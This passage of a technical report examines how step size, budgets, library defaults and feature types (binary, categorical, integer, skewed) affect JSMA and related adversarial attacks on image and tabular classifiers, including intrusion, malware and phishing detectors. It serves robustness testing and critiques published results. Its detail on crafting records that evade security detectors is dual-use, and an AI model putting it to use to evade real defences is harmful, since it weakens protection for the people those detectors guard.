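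A large step can even move the margin the wrong way. Suppose the margin is *g*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*) − 0.9 and the feature starts at 0.1, where the margin is −0.54 and the slope is 3.2. Based on that slope, moving the feature to 1 should raise the margin by 2.88, but the margin falls to −0.90. With θ = 0.1, the margin rises to −0.26, then −0.06, then 0.06, so the attack succeeds after three steps.

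A poor estimate wastes a change that JSMA cannot undo, but it never produces a false success, because the attack runs the classifier after every change. Large steps also help where the output surface is flat, as it is near (1, 0) in the AND network of the previous section.

### Remaining range in a linear classifier

A linear classifier's score has the same slope everywhere, so the derivative exactly predicts how the score changes for a step of any length. Step size still affects the result, because features differ in how far they can move.

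In this example, the input has three features between 0 and 1, with values (0.8, 0.1, 0.9), and the target's margin is −0.95. The margin changes by 2.0, 1.5 and −1.2 per unit increase in the first, second and third features. The attack only raises features, one at a time, so it can't use the third, because that would lower the margin. The table shows the results for five combinations of ranking and step size.

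| Ranking and step size | Iterations | Total movement | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, θ = 1 | 2 | x₁ by 0.2, x₂ by 0.9 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Derivative, θ = 0.1, repeats allowed | 6 | x₁ by 0.2, x₂ by 0.4 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Derivative × remaining range, θ = 1 | 1 | x₂ by 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Derivative × remaining range, θ = 0.1, repeats allowed | 7 | x₂ by 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
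| Derivative, θ = 0.1, one change per feature | 2 | x₁ by 0.1, x₂ by 0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | −0.60 (fails) |

Ranking by derivative puts x₁ first, although x₁ can move only 0.2 further and so can add at most 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the margin. The second feature can add 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, which is enough on its own. Taylor JSMA multiplies each derivative by the remaining range, so it picks the second feature first.

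Smaller steps halve the ℓ2 distance in the second row but don't affect how many features the attack changes. In a linear classifier, the ranking stays the same between iterations, so the attack keeps raising x₁ until it reaches 1 and then moves on to x₂. In a deep network, the ranking can change after every step. With small steps, the attack may then change many features a little instead of a few features a lot, which raises the ℓ0 distance.

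The attack in the last row fails because it can change each feature only once, and changing both usable features adds only 0.35 to the margin. Two testers who both report "θ = 0.1" may therefore have run very different attacks.

With small steps, an attack stops just past the class boundary, here with a margin of 0.05. If the tester then converts the record back to its original units and rounds x₂ down from 0.50 to 0.46, the margin falls to −0.01 and the classifier labels the record correctly again. The first attack ends with a margin of 0.80, so it would still succeed after far more rounding.

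### The 2015 experiments on digits

Papernot and colleagues chose θ = +1 to change as few pixels as possible. They had observed that smaller steps and negative steps both increased the number of changed pixels, though they published no figures by step size.

The first test used ten digits, one from each class, and set no limit on the number of changed pixels. The attack got every digit misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, whether it raised or lowered pixel values. When it raised them, it changed an average of 4.06% of the image's pixels, with a range from 0.26% (a single pair) to 13.78%.

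The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets of MNIST. With nine target classes per image, this makes 270,000 attempts. The budget was Υ = 14.5% of the 784 pixels. Since each iteration changes two pixels, the limit on iterations was

$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \times 14.5}{2 \times 100} \right\rfloor = 56,$$

or at most 112 pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 per image. Including the failures, which ran until the budget was gone, the average was 4.44%.

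Papernot and colleagues raised the budget Υ until further increases made little difference to the success rate. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the attack can do, but the resulting 97.10% success rate describes an attacker who can change as many pixels as the method can use, and a real attacker may be limited to fewer.

Lowering pixels with θ = −1 worked much less well. Of 9,000 attempts, 64.7% succeeded, and these changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. The lower average does not show that lowering pixels requires fewer changes, because it excludes the 35.3% of attempts that failed. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing brightness removes information the network could use. A simpler explanation is that MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background, and a black pixel cannot get darker, so this attack can only erase parts of the stroke.

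The results by class fit this explanation. When raising pixel values, the attack had the most difficulty producing a 1 or a 7 and the least producing a 0, 8 or 9. Adding brightness cannot remove the strokes that a 1 lacks. The attack easily got images of 1, 7 and 9 misclassified as other digits, but had difficulty with images of 0, 2 and 8. Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that, in the difficult cases, most of the extra changes were needed to leave the original class. Reaching the target class from there took about the same number of changes in all cases.

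### How much distortion people tolerated

An altered digit is an adversarial example only if it still shows the original digit. Papernot and colleagues tested this by asking 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | People | Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
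| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| θ = +1, up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 184 (with the row below) | 1,707 (with the row below) | 95% | 90% |
| θ = +1, more than 14.29% changed | | | | 71% |
| Various θ | 203 | 5,355 | 96% | 95% |

The three groups add up to 461 people, so some of the 349 probably took part more than once. The last group named about 90% of images correctly at θ = −1 and θ = +1. For θ between −0.7 and +0.7, they were as accurate as on unaltered images.

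The 14.29% threshold equals 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change within its budget. The study therefore supports this budget for MNIST, but it doesn't show how much distortion it takes before people begin to make mistakes. The paper's claim that people "cannot perceive the perturbation" also goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment asked them to name the digit, and someone can read a digit easily and still notice bright specks around it.

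The results for θ concern only the appearance of the images, so they don't settle whether smaller steps are better overall. An attack with θ = 0.7 may need more pixels than one with θ = 1, and the extra pixels could cancel the gain in legibility. Neither result helps to set θ or Υ for network records, where nobody judges a change by eye. The budget for those records has to come from the number of fields an attacker controls.

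### Choosing the direction at each step

The standard attack requires the tester to choose a target class and one direction for all features. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, made both choices optional. Their non-targeted JSMA, the untargeted attack of the previous section, needs no target but still uses one direction. Their Maximal JSMA also chooses the direction, and each iteration runs as follows:

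1. Compute α and β for every pair of features and every class, including the correct one.
2. Select the pair and class with the highest value of −αβ.
3. If the selected class is a wrong one, raise both features if α is positive and lower them if it is negative. If it is the correct class, do the opposite.
4. Move both features by θ, but never past 0 or 1, and never further than a bound ε from their original values.
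5. Remove a feature from the search if it has reached 0 or 1, or if it has just reversed direction.

The last rule requires a record of each feature's previous direction. Without it, the attack could raise and lower the same feature indefinitely.

The bound ε limits the ℓ∞ distance and shortens the remaining range. A feature that started at $x^0$ and is now at $x$ can rise by at most $\min(1,\, x^0 + \varepsilon) - x$. In the linear example with ε = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, raising x₁ by 0.2 and x₂ by 0.3 brings the margin to −0.10, where an attack that can only raise features fails. Maximal JSMA can also lower x₃ by 0.1, which adds 0.12 and gives a margin of 0.02. The tighter bound increases the ℓ0 distance from 2 to 3.

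The published pseudocode removes features that reach 0 or 1 but not those that reach the ε bound. If both features in the highest-scoring pair are at the ε bound, neither moves, the derivatives stay the same and the attack selects the same pair again. An implementation should therefore remove a feature as soon as it reaches either limit.

Wiyatno and Xu compared the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, without limiting the number of iterations. The most complete figures come from networks that they had trained on the probabilities of an earlier network, without the strong softening that defensive distillation uses. They found that this kind of training made little difference to the attacks. With θ = 1 and derivatives of the probabilities, about 100% of attempts succeeded, and the average numbers of changed features were:

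| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Targeted, lowering | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Non-targeted, raising | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-targeted, lowering | 17.8 | 34.2 | 23.5 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Maximal JSMA needed the fewest changes on MNIST, but targeted JSMA that increased pixel values did better on the other two datasets. The comparison favours the targeted attacks, because Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target class for each image, which a tester could find only by running the attack against all nine classes. Maximal JSMA considers every class and both directions in each iteration, but it still needed more changes on those two datasets, probably because it can move the image towards one wrong class in one iteration and another in the next, so that some changes work against each other.

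Attacks that lower pixel values almost always succeeded on MNIST, compared with 64.7% of the time in 2015. Lowering pixels therefore works well when any wrong class will do, but poorly when the attack has to reach every target class within a budget.

The best direction also depends on the features' starting values. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering pixels took almost twice as many changes as raising them but gave a slightly smaller ℓ2 distance, 2.96 compared with 3.16. Wiyatno and Xu attribute this to the dark backgrounds of most images. Many columns of an encoded network record are also 0, so an attack that only lowers features would have few it could change.

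The version of Maximal JSMA that Combey and colleagues ran on traffic signs differs in that its pseudocode starts by excluding every feature at either limit, even though a feature at 0 can still increase. This probably excludes few pixels in a photograph, but in a record made up of 0/1 columns it would exclude every feature before the first iteration.

The attacks of Wiyatno and Xu needed more changes when they used logits instead of probabilities. On MNIST, targeted JSMA with rising pixels went from 17.9 to 52.0 changes, while Maximal JSMA went only from 14.1 to 15.3. These results contradict the preference for logits in the 2015 paper, at least for attacks on the easiest class. After defensive distillation, however, all attacks that used logits succeeded on more than 95% of images, while those that used probabilities succeeded on at most 5%.

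### What smaller steps changed in practice

Wiyatno and Xu also ran Maximal JSMA with θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. Together with their results for θ = 1 and ε = 1, this gives a direct measurement of the trade-off that Papernot and colleagues had only described:

| Dataset | Success, θ = 1 | Success, θ = 0.1 | Features changed, θ = 1 | Features changed, θ = 0.1 | ℓ2, θ = 1 | ℓ2, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
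| MNIST | 100% | 98.2% | 14.9 | 31.5 | 3.04 | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 99.5% | 18.7 | 30.3 | 3.42 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 17.4 | 23.3 | 2.16 | 0.54 |

Smaller steps doubled the number of changed features on MNIST and increased it by about a third on CIFAR-10. They also reduced the ℓ2 distance by 44% on MNIST and by 75% or more on the other datasets. Judging from the averages, a changed feature typically moved by about 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, or roughly one step. The attack spread its changes over many features and rarely changed the same one twice.

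Part of the increase may come from ε, since when a feature can move only half the range, other features often have to change too. The experiment changed both settings at once, so it can't separate their effects. The bound probably also explains the slightly lower success rates, because there was no limit on iterations.

The relevant column of the table depends on the attacker. For an attacker who can adjust every field slightly, θ = 0.1 gives the more relevant result. For one who fully controls three fields, the main constraint is the number of features they can change, so θ = 1 or a ranking by remaining range is a better choice.

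### What the budget should count

In the 2015 formula, Υ is a share of the pixels, but the program enforces it by counting iterations. With θ = 1, the two are equivalent because each iteration uses up two new pixels. With θ = 0.1 and repeated changes, 56 iterations allow 112 steps of 0.1, enough to move only 11 pixels across their full range. Moving 112 pixels that far would take 560 iterations. If a tester lowers θ but keeps the same iteration limit, the attack gets weaker and the classifier looks more robust. Counting the distinct features changed separately from the iterations avoids this.

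Without any budget, the success rate says very little. When Combey and colleagues removed the limit on changed features, untargeted Taylor JSMA succeeded on 100% of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The useful information lies in how quickly success rises with the budget. Papernot and colleagues summarise this in a "hardness" measure, for which they ran the attack at nine budgets from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. If τ is the success rate at each budget and ε is here the average share of pixels changed, the hardness of turning class *s* into class *t* is

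$$H(s,t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{8} (\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)\,\frac{\varepsilon_{k+1} + \varepsilon_k}{2}.$$

If success rises from 50% to 90% while the average change grows from 2% to 4% of the pixels, this part of the sum contributes 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%. The measure is unreliable when success levels off below 100%. If success for a pair of classes never exceeds 30%, the other 70% of images add nothing to the sum, so the pair can have a lower hardness than one for which the attack always succeeds. Plotting success against budget avoids this problem.

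A fixed budget can also hide much of the benefit of a defence. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data, the attack's success rate fell by only 7.2%, but the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. Similarly, when Combey and colleagues added 20,000 examples made with JSMA, the success rate fell from 87.3% to 77.9%, and the average number of changed pixels in successful attempts rose from 44.6 to 54.5. The defence would probably have looked much better on a budget of 50 pixels.

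JSMA never reverses a change, so the number of features it changes is only an upper limit on the number needed. Combey and colleagues compared it with an ℓ0 attack by Carlini and Wagner that starts with many changed features and drops those that matter least. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the ℓ0 attack succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 25.0 features on average. JSMA changed 46.1 on the full test set and Taylor JSMA changed 37.5. However, the ℓ0 attack took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples, compared with 100 seconds for the JSMA variants.

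An option that takes less computation is to check each change after JSMA has succeeded and undo any that weren't needed. In the linear example, the attack with θ = 1 ends at a margin of 0.80. Restoring x₁ to 0.8 lowers the margin to 0.40, so changing one feature was enough, the same result as ranking by remaining range.

Stopping at the first success can be a disadvantage when the altered images must also fool a different model. Combey and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier whose internals they treated as unknown. They trained a substitute network on the classifier's outputs, attacked the substitute and then tested the altered images on the original classifier. Images that had only just crossed the substitute's decision boundary often failed to fool the original, so they let the attack continue after it had succeeded until it had made an exact number of changes. For untargeted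 Taylor JSMA on probabilities, increasing this budget from 3% to 5% of the features raised the success rate from 98.6% to 100% on the substitute and from 70.7% to 77.2% on the original classifier.

### Library defaults

Many testers run JSMA from a library and may never set these options themselves. The public implementations in CleverHans, Torchattacks and MindArmour differ in nearly all of them. MindArmour is a library for Huawei's machine-learning framework, and its implementation is documented in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma* (2019).

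| Setting | CleverHans | Torchattacks | MindSpore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1 | 1 | 1 × the data range |
| Budget | All features | 10% of features | None, but at most 1,000 iterations |
| Changes allowed per feature | 1 | 1 | 3 as documented, 4 in the code |
| Target if the tester names none | A random other class | The next class number | The tester must name one |
| Most columns changed in a 123-column record | 122 | 14 | 123 |

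On an encoded NSL-KDD record, the default settings in CleverHans would let JSMA change almost nine times as many columns as the defaults in Torchattacks would. The resulting success rates would not be comparable, even though testers using either library could correctly report JSMA with θ = 1.

CleverHans and Torchattacks remove each feature from the search after one change, whatever the step size. Setting θ = 0.1 in either library therefore gives the last row of the linear example, where the attack fails at −0.60, rather than the gradual attack of the second row. To make small steps add up, a tester has to change the code so that a feature leaves the search only when it reaches its limit.

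MindSpore's code can change the same feature more than once. Its documentation gives a default maximum of three changes per feature, but the code removes a feature only after the fourth change, when its count exceeds three. In the linear example, x₂ needs four steps of 0.1, so the attack would fail under a strict limit of three, with the margin left at −0.10.

The same code also lets a feature pair with itself, which the other two libraries prevent. A feature paired with itself moves by 2θ in one iteration. With derivatives of probabilities, the highest-scoring pair is always the top feature paired with itself, so the real step size is twice the stated one.

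There are further problems in the handling of direction and targets:

- In CleverHans, a negative θ makes the attack select features that it ought to lower, but the code then subtracts the negative number and raises them. With θ = −1, a feature at 0.5 would go to 1.5, outside the permitted range.
- Torchattacks adds 1 to the class number to get its default target and assumes ten classes. For a detector with classes 0 and 1, the default target for class 1 is class 2, which does not exist.
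- None of the three checks that the best score is above zero. If no pair meets the sign conditions, the search normally returns the first position in the table of scores, and the attack changes the first feature for no reason.

The third problem is easy to miss on images, where the first feature is a corner pixel. In a record, the first feature is the first column, and a tester who sees that column change repeatedly could mistake it for an influential one.

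## Setting the step size for binary, categorical, integer and skewed features

The JSMA variants described so far move every selected feature by the same θ, which suits pixels but not the columns of a network record. A step of 0.1 gives a yes/no column a meaningless value. The same step adds 2 to a count that runs from 0 to 20, and 100 million to a byte count that runs up to one billion. A tester therefore needs a separate step rule for each type of feature.

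### Binary features

A binary feature can only be flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, this means θ = +1 for a feature at 0 and θ = −1 for a feature at 1. Other scales need other values of θ. For example, many classifiers take standardised inputs, where each feature has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. If a binary feature is 1 in only 1% of records, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its two standardised values are about 10 apart and θ = 1 covers about a tenth of the flip.

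With steps smaller than 1, the attack can stop at an impossible value of a binary feature and miss a full flip that would have worked. Suppose that the target's margin is −0.3 and rises by 0.8 per unit of a binary feature that is now 0. With θ = 0.1, the attack stops after four steps, when the feature is at 0.4 and the margin is 0.02. This counts as a success, but rounding 0.4 to 0 restores the original record and the correct answer. A full flip would have produced a margin of 0.5 and a possible record. The fault is easy to spot because the column contains values other than 0 and 1 and the success rate drops sharply after rounding.

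Derivatives are unreliable over a full flip, so a tester with few binary features can instead flip each one in turn, run the classifier each time and keep the best flip. For a record with 123 columns, this takes at most 123 runs per iteration.

Some binary features can flip in only one direction. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues studied this case in *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017; first version 2016), an early adaptation of JSMA to discrete data. Their classifier separated harmless Android apps from malicious ones using binary features such as the permissions an app requests. Removing a feature could break the malicious program, so the attack only changed zeros to ones. It also used only entries in the app's manifest, a file that lists permissions and components, because adding an entry there doesn't change the program's behaviour. Each iteration added the absent feature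 with the largest derivative for the "harmless" output, up to a limit of 20 features. The attack misled the classifier on 63% of the malware samples. These settings amount to θ = +1 with one change per feature, so JSMA's defaults for images also suit binary features that an attacker can only add.

### Categories

Suppose a UDP record has one-hot columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP, and the target's margin has derivatives of 1.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with respect to them. Switching the protocol lowers one column and raises another, so the predicted gain is the raised column's derivative minus the lowered column's.

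| Change | Result | Predicted gain | Possible record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch UDP to TCP | (1, 0, 0) | 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 | Yes |
| Switch UDP to ICMP | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Raise TCP alone | (1, 1, 0) | 1.1 | No |
| Raise TCP and ICMP as a pair | (1, 1, 1) | 1.6 | No |

An attack that treats the columns as separate features selects the impossible changes first because they have the highest predicted gains. It also misranks the protocol against other features. A numerical feature with a predicted gain of 0.9 should rank above the switch to TCP, but the attack ranks it lower because it compares 0.9 with the figure of 1.1.

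The derivative of a single one-hot column has no fixed meaning, so JSMA can give different results for two classifiers that agree on every possible record. The three columns always add up to 1 in a possible record, so if the classifier is linear, subtracting 1.2 from all three weights and adding 1.2 to the constant term does not change the output for any such record. The derivatives become −0.1, −0.9 and −0.7, and an attack that only raises columns now rejects all three, although switching to TCP would still gain 0.8.

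The difference between two columns' derivatives doesn't have this problem. The tester should score each alternative category by its derivative minus that of the current category, change both columns in one move and count the move as one changed feature. To detect violations, the tester should check that the columns add up to 1 and that each column is exactly 0 or 1, because checking only the sum would accept (0.3, 0.7, 0).

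Numbering the categories, for example TCP = 0, UDP = 1 and ICMP = 2, rules out impossible combinations but introduces an arbitrary order. The derivative then describes a move towards the next number, and the attack can change TCP to ICMP only by passing through UDP or by using a step of 2.

### Integers

Rescaling an integer feature from the range 0 to 20 to the range 0 to 1 makes one unit equal to 0.05, so a step of θ = 0.02 is only 0.4 units. If the attack rounds after every iteration, a value of 7 becomes 7.4 and then 7 again. The record hasn't changed, so the derivatives haven't either, and the attack keeps selecting the same feature until its iterations run out.

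With this fault, the attack uses its full budget and has a 0% success rate, as it might against a robust model. The fault can be identified from the number of changed features, which is also 0. When a working attack fails, it normally changes many features and the record is still classified correctly.

A step slightly above half a unit causes a milder error. With θ = 0.03, the value moves by 0.6 units and rounds up to a whole one, so the real step is 0.05, two-thirds larger than the tester reports. Choosing a whole number of units *k* avoids both faults:

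$$\theta_i = \frac{k}{\max_i - \min_i}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

Alternatively, the attack can store an unrounded value and give the classifier a rounded copy. In the example, the stored value goes from 7 to 7.4 and then 7.8, and the classifier receives 7, 7 and 8. Rounding only once, after the attack finishes, also prevents the stall, but it can move an example that is just past the class boundary back across it.

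### Skewed counts

Byte counts, durations and incomes usually have many small values and a few enormous ones. Suppose that 100,000 records include one transfer of a billion bytes and that all the others are close to 500 bytes. The largest record sets the range, so θ = 0.01 means ten million bytes. The standard deviation is much smaller, about 3.2 million bytes, but it too comes almost entirely from that one record. A logarithmic scale,

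$$x' = \frac{\ln(1 + x)}{\ln(1 + 10^9)},$$

turns equal steps into equal percentage changes. Here, a step of 0.01 is an increase of about 23%.

| Scale | One step of 0.01 from 500 bytes | One step of 0.01 from 1,000,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10,000,500 | 11,000,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 32,000 | about 1,032,000 |
| Logarithm | about 615 | about 1,230,000 |

Of the three, only the logarithm keeps the small transfer small. However, at counts of 0 and 1, a 23% step is less than half a byte, so rounding leaves those counts unchanged. The logarithm also treats adding 115 bytes and adding 230,000 bytes as equal effort, which may be wrong for an attacker who pays for bandwidth.

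The classifier's scaling is part of the test, so the tester has to leave it unchanged, but can still choose the step in bytes and convert it to that scale. If the classifier scales by range, adding 115 bytes is a step of 0.000000115. Such a step will rarely change the classification, because even transfers of 500 and 100,000 bytes differ by only 0.0001 on this scale, and the classifier has probably learnt little from that difference. This failure is a property of the classifier, unlike the stall caused by rounding.

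A step that is too large is noticeable only in the original units. A value of 0.01 looks harmless in a scaled record, so the tester should convert the altered records back to those units and compare them with the bulk of the training data.

### Ranking moves instead of features

When features have different step sizes, the steepest derivative no longer identifies the best change. The table compares four candidate changes to a toy record. The predicted gain is the derivative of the target's margin multiplied by the step, which is either a common θ of 0.1 or the distance the feature would actually move in a permitted change.

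| Feature | Derivative | Gain with θ = 0.1 | Permitted move | Gain from permitted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent, now 500 | 6 | 0.60 | Add 115 bytes | 0.0000007 |
| Failed logins, 0 to 20 | 4 | 0.40 | Add 1 | 0.20 |
| Protocol, UDP to TCP | 1.1 and 0.3 | 0.11 (TCP column alone) | Switch category | 0.80 |
| Yes/no column, now 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Flip | 0.90 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. With a common step, the attack would start by adding 100 million bytes.

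The saliency map can accommodate such moves with a small change. If a move *m* changes column *i* by $d_i$, and α and β are the derivatives defined earlier for the target and for the other classes, the two totals and the score are

$$A_m = \sum_i \alpha_i d_i, \qquad B_m = \sum_i \beta_i d_i, \qquad S_m = A_m\,|B_m| \quad \text{when } A_m > 0 \text{ and } B_m < 0.$$

Every other move scores 0. Because $d_i$ can be positive or negative, one formula covers increases, decreases and category switches, and the attack no longer has to move all features in the same direction.

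### CaFA: step rules in a complete attack

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) builds similar rules into an attack on neural networks that classify tabular data. The attack adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack on images, and does not use a saliency map. In each iteration, PGD moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then pulls back any feature that has passed a set bound.

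TabPGD, the part of CaFA that alters the record, adapts the move to the type of feature:

- A continuous feature moves by α × *R*, where *R* is the feature's range and α (here a step factor, not the derivative in the saliency map) is the same for all features.
- An integer feature moves by the same rule and then rounds to the nearest whole number.
- For a categorical feature, TabPGD adds up each column's derivatives over all iterations so far and picks the category with the largest total.

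The bound also scales with the range, so no ordered feature may move further than ε × *R* from its original value. In the experiments, ε was 1/30 and α was 1/3000, with 100 iterations from a random starting point within the bound. The attack stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the input.

The rule for categories agrees with the earlier example. The current category's derivative is the same in every comparison, so the category with the largest derivative also offers the largest gain. Adding up the derivatives probably keeps the attack from switching back and forth. But the rule accepts any category that beats the current one, even narrowly, and ε does not limit categories. TabPGD therefore tends to change many features, an average of 5.5 out of 10 in successful and possible records from a dataset of phishing websites.

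The integer rule brings back the stalling problem. With a step of 1/3000 of the range, rounding to the nearest whole number erases every step for any feature with a range below 1,500. For ranges below 30, the bound itself is smaller than one unit. Integers did change in practice, and in one example a web address grew from 112 to 113 characters. The random start, the later repair stage or details of the code may explain this. Anyone who reimplements TabPGD should count how often its integer features change. Scaling by range also does not solve the problem of skew, since a byte count with a maximum of one billion could still move by 33 million.

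To reduce the number of changed features, Ben-Tov and colleagues run TabPGD repeatedly and freeze one feature after each run. They score feature *i* by

$$p_i = \frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the error and $\delta_i$ the change that TabPGD made. The feature with the lowest score contributed least, so it keeps its original value from then on. For a category, they add up the scores of its columns. A switch from UDP to TCP with derivatives of 0.3 and 1.1 would score 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, the same difference as before. The procedure, called CWL0, ends when it makes no further progress or after 30 rounds.

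The last stage enforces rules that link several features. CaFA extracts these rules from the training data as denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that may not occur together. In a dataset of bank customers, for instance, someone the bank had never contacted cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign. If the altered record breaks a rule, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions) changes some of its features so that it complies. The solver may change up to half of the features, and a binary search looks for the smallest number that works.

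### What CaFA achieved

The table gives the share of records that were misclassified and also satisfied the extracted rules, for a standard neural network on three datasets. C-PGD and MoEvA2 are earlier attacks on constrained data. C-PGD adds a penalty for broken rules to PGD, and MoEvA2 searches with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult (incomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
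| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

Plain PGD fooled the network on every record, but nearly all the records it produced were impossible. TabPGD did better even without the solver, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the step rules because PGD also had a much looser bound. Freezing features helped further because making fewer changes to a record leaves fewer ways to break a constraint.

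On the phishing data, the solver raised compliance from 49.6% to 93.3% for TabPGD with CWL0, but misclassification fell from 94.0% to 63.5% because some repairs undid the attack. With the solver applied, CWL0 no longer improved the success rate, but it cut the number of changed features from 5.5 to 3.1.

The figures also depend on the rules. The rule set for the bank data caught 75.1% of the records that Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately made impossible, and it wrongly rejected 11.7% of untouched test records. With a much weaker set, CaFA's success rate on this dataset rose from about 30% to about 78%. Under the rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learnt in 2021, CaFA succeeded on 87.6% of phishing records, compared with the 60% they reported for their own attacks.

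Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to make by hand the changes that the attacks called for. With the best attack variants, about 55% of the pages evaded the researchers' own detector. Applying the extracted rules gave no advantage over changing few features, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different kinds of links. Eleven pages are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result supports keeping the number of changes low even when the tester has a set of rules.

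### Attacks that leave categories alone

An attack can also leave one type of feature unchanged. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran five attacks designed for images on 11 tabular datasets, three of which contain categories. On a dataset of electricity prices, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) changed 99% of the numerical columns and none of the categorical ones in all three neural networks. FGSM is PGD with a single large step, and BIM is PGD without the random start. Two attacks that minimise the ℓ2 distance also left the categories almost unchanged. Only PGD regularly changed the categorical columns, altering about half of them.

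He and colleagues interpret this as a bias of the algorithms towards numerical features. But FGSM moves every column with a nonzero derivative by the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with such a bias. With values limited to the range from 0 to 1, roughly half of the zeros should rise and the rest should stay at 0. The benchmark's logistic regression models came close to this, with FGSM changing 40% to 52% of categorical columns. The 0% rate in the neural networks suggests that the derivatives for these columns were zero, or that the code removed the changes afterwards. PGD's 50% would then come from its random start, which moves columns before the attack computes any derivative.

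PGD's changes were probably not valid categories either. The Adult dataset has 8 categorical features spread over 99 columns, and switching all 8 changes only 16 columns, or 16%. If the benchmark's rate counts columns, as its totals suggest, changing half of them must break the one-hot encoding. Before concluding that a classifier resists changes to categories, it is worth checking that the derivatives of those columns aren't all zero and that the attack produced some valid switches.

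The benchmark also includes a case where the steps were too large. BIM's success against one type of network fell as the bound grew, from 100% to about 40% on a physics dataset. Reducing the step from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the iterations from 10 to 20 removed the drop. The larger steps had apparently moved records past the region where the network erred, so the network looked more robust under a larger bound.

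### Impossible category values

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an attack ignores feature types. They tested an intrusion detector made of decision trees on 1,000 network records with four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. One attack was HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's answers and no derivatives.

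In its original form, HopSkipJump put values of up to 247,739 into the connection state columns, where only 0 and 1 are allowed. The same maximum appeared in every such column, so the attack probably used a single range for all features, including the byte count. The 1,000 altered records contained more than 8,000 active connection states instead of 1,000. Still, 81.8% of the records changed their predicted class, so a tester who looked only at this figure would have called the detector very weak.

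Silva and colleagues also tested repairing the records after the attack, by rounding integers and keeping only the largest column of each category, and the rate fell to 42.9%. The drop mostly reflects the late repair, since the attack had searched among impossible records. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data that received the permitted category combinations in advance, changed the prediction for 89.2% of records. The detector was therefore about as weak as HopSkipJump's invalid records had suggested, though those records were not sound evidence of the weakness.

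A third attack, ZOO, changed nothing and had a success rate of 0%. It estimates derivatives by making tiny changes to the input and measuring their effect. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so the estimates were probably all zero. The steps were too small to have any effect, as with the integer that always rounds back to 7.

To discount unrealistic records, Silva and colleagues give less weight to successes beyond a set distance from the original record. This limit is 2 for each categorical feature plus the typical size of each numerical one, about 4 in total here. HopSkipJump's typical distance was 147, so the adjustment reduced its success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The adjustment cannot replace a validity check, however, because the extra penalty for invalid categories applies only beyond the limit, and an impossible record close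 to the original still counts in full.

It can also make a classifier look too robust. The detector scored 13 out of 100 against the strongest valid attacks but 73 against the strongest original ones, because the adjustment had discounted nearly all of the original attacks' successes. Silva and colleagues present the higher score as an example of how testing with unsuitable attacks can mislead.

### Judging size by plausibility

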